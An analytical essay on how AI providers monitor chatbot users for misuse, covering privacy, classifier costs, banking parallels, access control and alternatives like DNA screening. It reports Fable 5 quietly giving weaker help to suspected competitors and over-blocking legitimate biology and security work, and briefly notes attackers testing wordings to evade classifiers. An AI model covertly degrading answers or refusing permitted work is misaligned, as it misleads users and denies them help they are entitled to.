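The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has urged chatbot companies to fight bulk demands for conversations in court, warn users before handing over their data, and publish how many demands they receive. Investigators can use demands for data to find out who wrote a particular prompt. Forbes reported in 2025 that federal investigators looking for the operator of a child abuse site had used a warrant to make OpenAI identify a user from prompts the user had described to an undercover agent. The foundation worries about bulk demands in particular because the same method could identify everyone who had asked about abortion pills.

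The Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union also object to online identity checks. They argue that the checks create collections of documents for hackers to steal, exclude people without documents, and deter adults from legal speech. The Supreme Court gave this argument limited weight in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. But that law concerned material the state may keep from children, while people use general-purpose chatbots to discuss almost any subject.

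Providers mostly respond to privacy concerns by saying that their checks are narrow, as Anthropic did when it introduced its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI has gone further, arguing that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a doctor or lawyer. In September 2025 he promised security features that would keep users' data private even from OpenAI's employees, with exceptions for serious misuse and threats to life.

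Both sides accept that people should read some conversations, and both want to protect the rest. The critics doubt that these exceptions will stay rare, and the company can't settle that with a promise. It would help if the company published how many conversations its employees read each year and how many of those turned out to be harmless.

### Can providers look without seeing?

#### Checks on the user's device

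A phone or laptop could run the misuse classifier itself and alert the provider only if it found something dangerous. Apple announced a similar system in 2021 to find known child abuse images on iPhones. Apple would have learned nothing until the system found about 30 matches. Security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

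This method offers little privacy for hosted chatbots, and less than for photo libraries, because the provider's computers still have to receive a message in order to answer it. Detection is also weak, because attackers have the classifier and can switch it off or privately test different wordings until one gets through.

#### Checks inside sealed hardware

Confidential computing is a more promising way to protect privacy. The user's device encrypts the message, and only a sealed part of the provider's hardware can decrypt it. The model and the classifier both run there, and the hardware releases a conversation to reviewers only if the classifier flags it. Employees can't read unflagged conversations, and the company has no readable copies to give a court that asks for them.

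A provider that keeps no records of conversations can't search them later for a newly discovered method of attack, and it can't easily connect innocent-looking questions spread across several accounts. Keeping encrypted records and searching them inside the sealed hardware would restore some of this ability, but it would also make function creep possible again. Under either design, people whom the classifier wrongly flags, such as novelists, lose their privacy.

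#### Keeping less, for less time

When a provider keeps logs only briefly, it can't review a user's earlier activity. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by software developers for up to 30 days, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Short retention makes slow projects the hardest to detect. If somebody spreads ten suspicious questions evenly over a year, a 30-day log contains fewer than one of them on average, and a seven-day log usually contains none.

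A provider can reduce the loss of privacy by deleting conversations and keeping only the classifier's scores. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them as violations, and to keep their scores for up to seven. Ten moderately high scores over a year might justify a closer look at a user. A score reveals much less than a conversation, but it can still leave a microbiology student with a record of suspected misuse for years.

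#### Summaries of crowds

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in a 2024 paper, lets analysts study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations.
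4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check looks for private details that have slipped through.

An analyst might then learn that many people ask for help with job applications, without learning who they are. In a test on invented conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Clio has also helped with enforcement by revealing a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines, although few of their conversations looked suspicious individually. Anthropic removed the accounts. The company can therefore still trace a pattern back to the people behind it when it wants to.

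Clio's third step protects privacy by hiding anything rare, so it would discard a lone person's questions about how to grow a pathogen. Clio therefore works much better against spammers and fraud rings, which leave hundreds of similar conversations, than against the lone attacker, who matters most to the argument for monitoring. Against that attacker, Clio can help only indirectly. For example, it can show that a classifier keeps flagging harmless students, so that Anthropic can correct the classifier and reviewers read fewer innocent people's conversations.

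## What monitoring costs and whether lighter measures would do

Monitoring reduces people's privacy. It also requires companies to pay for computers and reviewers, and scientists and security staff lose useful help when a system misclassifies them as attackers. All of these drawbacks count against premise 5, and so does any lighter measure that would work equally well.

### What providers and their customers pay

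Misuse classifiers have become much cheaper to run. The ones Anthropic described in early 2025, which block help with weapons, added 23.7 per cent to the computing a model needs, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Their successors add about 1 per cent. A detector that needs very little computing checks calculations the model has already made in processing a message, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the new system, reports that the system needs a fortieth of the computing of the team's baseline classifier. If a company spent $10 billion a year on answering users (an invented figure), its classifier bill would fall from about $2.4 billion to about $100 million.

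The other direct expenses look manageable too. The eight full-time reviewers in the earlier example would cost at most a few million dollars a year, and a one-time identity check of 100 million users would cost $200 million if each check cost $2.

Losing customers could be more expensive. The Stack reports that the 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 put off some business customers. Anthropic responded with the system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, which also shifts some of the expense to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays the cloud company for storage and has its own staff review whatever is flagged. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the hundred largest American companies. Unlike a bank, a ten-person firm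 probably doesn't already employ people who can investigate a flag.

### What honest users lose

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless questions during a month of real use. At that rate, a service that received a billion harmless questions a day would refuse 500,000 of them, but most users would never notice.

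Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. This mostly helped patients, doctors and students. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic points out that a filter can't easily separate medical research from weapons research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

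The loss could be large. At the break-even point worked out below, a monitoring scheme would prevent 100 expected deaths a year. If its refusals delayed by one month a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, about 830 people would die. A refusal probably delays research much less, because scientists still have the weaker model and everything they used before. Even so, a provider that blocks biology should quickly find a way to let biologists back in. Anthropic has since set up a verification programme for life scientists.

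Security staff have also had legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cyber safeguards wrongly block 60 per cent fewer requests. Part of the reduction came from changing the rule to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write attacks that use them.

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, roughly half of them children. Others have a document but no institution to vouch for them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company's free plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution, so a biologist at a two-person start-up wouldn't qualify. That plan is a discount and doesn't control dangerous abilities, but a vetting programme that relied on the same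 evidence would exclude the same people.

Foreign users also risk being cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski write that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access and had no contractual remedy. Few of those countries could replace the models, because the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.

### What banks' experience suggests

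Banks have checked customers and reported suspicious ones for decades, so they provide the best measurements of what a large monitoring system costs and achieves. There is little evidence that these checks have succeeded, although *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls customer checks on AI computing "a natural extension" of their "success in finance".

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) explains that international standards require banks to verify their customers' identities, find out who really owns a company, and understand what the customer wants the account for. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that complying with financial crime rules cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023, though it sells compliance software and so has a commercial interest in a high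 estimate.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on this work. Their systems raised some 16 million alerts, which led to about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, the police typically followed up 4 per cent of reports. If that rate applied to all 19, the police followed up about one alert in 625, and each of those cost the banks over $90,000. The institute wants lighter rules, but its figures are similar to the earlier example in which one flagged chatbot user in a thousand was dangerous.

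The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered money, probably about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, calculated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what they recover. Neither estimate includes crimes that people never attempted because they couldn't hide the proceeds, and nobody has a good way to count those.

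Banks turn away innocent customers. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about a fifth of adults without an account gave a lack of documents as one of their reasons. Another survey that year found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) notes that banks commonly associate new accounts held by non-domestic customers with a higher risk of laundering, a description that also fits honest immigrants who have just arrived.

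Anti-money-laundering rules cost small banks proportionally more than large ones. The US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that the smallest spent about 2 per cent of their operating expenses on compliance, and the largest less than 1 per cent. A law that made every AI provider build a monitoring department would probably also favour the largest providers.

#### Where the comparison fails

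A launderer usually has to move money repeatedly, so banks have many chances to notice, but someone making a pathogen may need only one answer from an AI model. An AI company also sees only words and has to guess what the user will do with them, whereas a bank can see the money itself.

Monitoring is also easier to escape in AI than in banking, because an attacker can stop using Claude and download a model that nobody monitors. Nearly every country has agreed to apply the banking standards, so launderers face similar checks when they change banks.

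AI monitoring also has advantages over banks' checks for money laundering. Banks mostly report a suspicious payment after making it, but a classifier can block a dangerous answer before it does any harm. AI monitoring might be well worth having even if it reduced the risk of an engineered epidemic by only 1 per cent, whereas catching only 1 per cent of laundered money would be a failure.

The most transferable lesson from banking is that penalties can encourage over-reporting. Regulators punish banks for failing to file required reports but hardly ever for filing reports that waste police time. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 over its anti-money-laundering failures. A sensible bank therefore reports anything doubtful, and so would an AI company facing the same penalties.

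### How much would monitoring have to prevent?

One way to compare costs with benefits is to ask how much a scheme would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe to pay for itself:

required fall in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ harm from one catastrophe

Suppose monitoring costs $1 billion a year and each life is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to evaluate safety rules. An attack that killed a million people would then do $10 trillion of harm.

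| Catastrophe | Harm | Fall in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 1 million people | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attack that kills 10,000 people | $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Cyberattack with $10 billion of damage | $10 billion | 1 in 10 |

To cover its cost, the scheme would have to lower the risk of the cyberattack by 10 percentage points a year, a thousand times the reduction needed for the deadliest attack. Nobody could plausibly claim that for one rare event, but most cybercrime isn't rare. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, and cutting losses on that scale by 6 per cent would be enough. Much of that money went to investment frauds and other scams that need no hacking, so monitoring would have to catch ordinary fraudsters as well as hackers.

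#### Adding what the sum leaves out

The first missing cost is the loss of privacy. If 100 million users would each pay $20 a year to avoid having their conversations stored and searched, the scheme costs $3 billion in total. To justify that, it must lower the yearly risk of the million-death attack by 3 in 10,000. If they would each pay $100, it must lower the risk by 11 in 10,000.

Displacement reduces the benefit of monitoring. In an earlier illustration, models raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1 to 1.4 per cent, an increase of 40 in 10,000. If monitoring prevented only a quarter of that increase, as in the example where half of the attackers turned away found equal help elsewhere, it would lower the yearly risk by 10 in 10,000. That reduction is worth $10 billion a year, well above $3 billion.

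But the estimate of 1.4 per cent could easily be wrong. If there is only a one in ten chance that it is right, and models otherwise add nothing, the expected benefit falls to $1 billion, which is less than the $3 billion cost of monitoring everybody.

A narrower scheme would still be worth its cost. Suppose that 100,000 people want detailed help with dangerous pathogens, that vetting and monitoring them costs $100 million a year, and that each would pay $1,000 to avoid the scrutiny, which adds another $100 million. The scheme would cost $200 million and could bring nearly the whole $1 billion benefit, because somebody who never asks for such help can't get it. It would give up the chance to discover other people's plans from their ordinary conversations.

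None of these inputs is known reliably enough to establish whether a scheme is worth its cost. A fall of 1 in 10,000 in the annual chance of an attack would be too small to observe, since even over a century it would prevent only about 0.01 attacks on average. Honest estimates of how likely an attack is can also differ by a factor of 100. The calculation is more useful for comparing schemes than for approving one, because an error in the probability raises or lowers the estimated benefit of both schemes but leaves the difference in cost unchanged.

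Enormous stakes can easily make almost any measure look justified. At Bostrom's hypothetical price of $140 a person, the High-tech Panopticon would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. To pay for itself by preventing attacks that kill a million people, it would have to lower their yearly probability by about 11 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed 15 per cent of humanity, lowering the yearly probability by about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. That second calculation values the lives at roughly a hundred times the world's yearly output and leaves out the burden of wearing a camera around the neck. The benefit would also disappear if the Panopticon raised the yearly chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by 1 in 10,000.

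### Does access control pick winners?

Whoever chooses the users of a powerful tool gives them an advantage over their competitors. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its competitors miss and win their customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists Anthropic's Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers as those who could get Mythos 5 at launch.

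The companies that monitor users have their own interests. When Fable 5 came out, it quietly gave weaker help to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to replicate its technology, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Anthropic apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits on developing advanced language models visible, Fortune (2026) reports, but it did not promise to remove them. Stopping someone from building a rival chatbot does not help prevent biological attacks unless that chatbot is itself dangerous, so the episode suggests that a company can use the same monitoring systems against both attackers and competitors.

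Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many AI companies' safety concerns are "very genuinely held". But he also points out, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that cheaper models threaten these companies' business. A company can have both motives, and an outsider can't easily tell which one produced a particular rule.

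Scientists also worry about being left out. *Getting Access*, a blog post from November 2026, relays rumours that a small group of American physicists was arranging preferred access to the leading AI companies' models, with a committee to consider which foreigners to admit. The post is largely hearsay and has nothing to do with weapons, but it shows how quickly researchers come to see access as something for insiders.

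OpenAI has rejected the idea of deciding centrally who may defend themselves. It also objects to reserving its tools for the "Fortune 50", according to *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that controls access can favour its friends just as a company can, and a company that it excludes can't simply switch to another AI provider.

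Defenders of access control rightly reply that someone always has to choose who may use dangerous tools. Even if a company never released a model, its own employees would have access to it. Governments also decide who may handle explosives or keep anthrax, and hardly anyone thinks that everyone should be allowed to. But this argument justifies restricting only dangerous abilities, and it doesn't settle who should do the choosing.

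Several rules would make favouritism harder. A company could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let an outside body hear appeals. It could keep restrictions on competitors separate from restrictions on attackers. It could also end each restriction once people can get the same ability from an open-weight model, because the restriction would then mainly hinder people who obey the rules.

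Companies don't seem to follow that last rule automatically. In late November 2026, Anthropic still listed Mythos 5 as restricted to approved partners, more than five months after its release, although open-weight models trail by about four to seven months in hacking. Perhaps none had caught up with Mythos 5 yet. Nobody has measured the delay in biology, so an expiry date there would have to depend on tests of what open models can do.

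### Would other measures do as well?

An attacker has to get through several stages, and asking a model for advice is only one of them.

| Measure | Stage it blocks | Could it replace monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Getting a pathogen's genetic material | Partly, for pathogens made from ordered DNA |
| Control of materials | Getting ingredients and equipment | Largely, for chemical weapons |
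| Software patching | Breaking into a computer | Eventually, for well-run organisations |
| Disease surveillance | Spread after release | No, but it limits the damage |
| Equal refusals for everyone | Getting advice from a hosted model | Yes, for most users' identity checks |

#### DNA and chemicals

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer if something matches. Many already do this voluntarily. The screening works whichever model the attacker used.

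Screening of DNA orders has also had serious gaps. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 supplied the DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them, and that a software update then caught about 97 per cent of those most likely to work. These gaps seem easier to close than those in a chatbot's safeguards, because screening software can at least check the exact sequence.

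A law could require every DNA supplier to screen orders. In 2024 the US government adopted rules that would make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace them. Screening can't stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory, and benchtop machines that make DNA could let buyers avoid the suppliers.

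Good screening would also make monitoring less valuable. If screening stopped nine in ten of the attackers whom monitoring would otherwise stop, the $1 billion benefit in the earlier calculation would fall to $100 million, and even the narrow scheme would no longer be worth its cost. Nobody has shown that screening works that well, so for now it makes sense to have both.

For chemical weapons, materials matter more than advice. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and bought its ingredients through front companies, so refusing to sell to it would have hindered it much more than refusing to answer its questions. Suppliers can notice a new company that orders large amounts of an unusual chemical. But in July 2023 the US Congress let lapse a programme that had required security measures at high-risk chemical plants and checked their staff against terrorist watchlists.

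#### Patches and early warnings

Patching a software flaw stops every attacker from exploiting it, including one with a private copy of an open-weight model, and doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Patching can't replace monitoring while hospitals and small firms take months to install fixes, but organisations that patch faster depend less on AI companies catching criminals.

Disease surveillance helps only after someone has released a pathogen, but it can catch the outbreak while it is still small. If infections double every three days, health officials who detect an outbreak 15 days earlier find 1/32 as many cases. They can test sewage or air travellers for unfamiliar viruses without knowing who is ill or who might be planning an attack.

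The same equipment works against natural epidemics, so it can be worth buying even if no terrorist ever attempts a biological attack. Suppose a natural pandemic kills 10 million people once every 50 years on average, or 200,000 a year. A warning system that cut deaths by 1 per cent would save 2,000 lives a year, twenty times as many as a monitoring scheme that only breaks even. These figures are also invented, but Covid-19 makes them more believable than any estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic.

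#### Refusing everyone

A provider could refuse the same dangerous requests from everyone. This requires a classifier but no identity checks, and the provider can delete each conversation as soon as it has answered. It also gives no company except the provider an advantage over its competitors.

The best classifiers make such refusals fairly hard to get around. Anthropic reports that testers found one serious weakness in its newer system in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Some of the tricks attackers use also make the model less competent, lowering its score on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to as low as 32 per cent. But a provider that stored nothing would still miss questions spread over several weeks.

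Applying the same restrictions to everyone would mostly burden honest experts. Professional biologists who used Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 worked under roughly this rule, and a vaccine researcher got the same weaker model as a stranger with no stated purpose. Identity checks are useful mainly for making exceptions to such a rule. Users who never ask for an exception don't need to identify themselves, while a virologist who wants one can reasonably expect the provider to ask for her name and employer and to keep a record of what she does.
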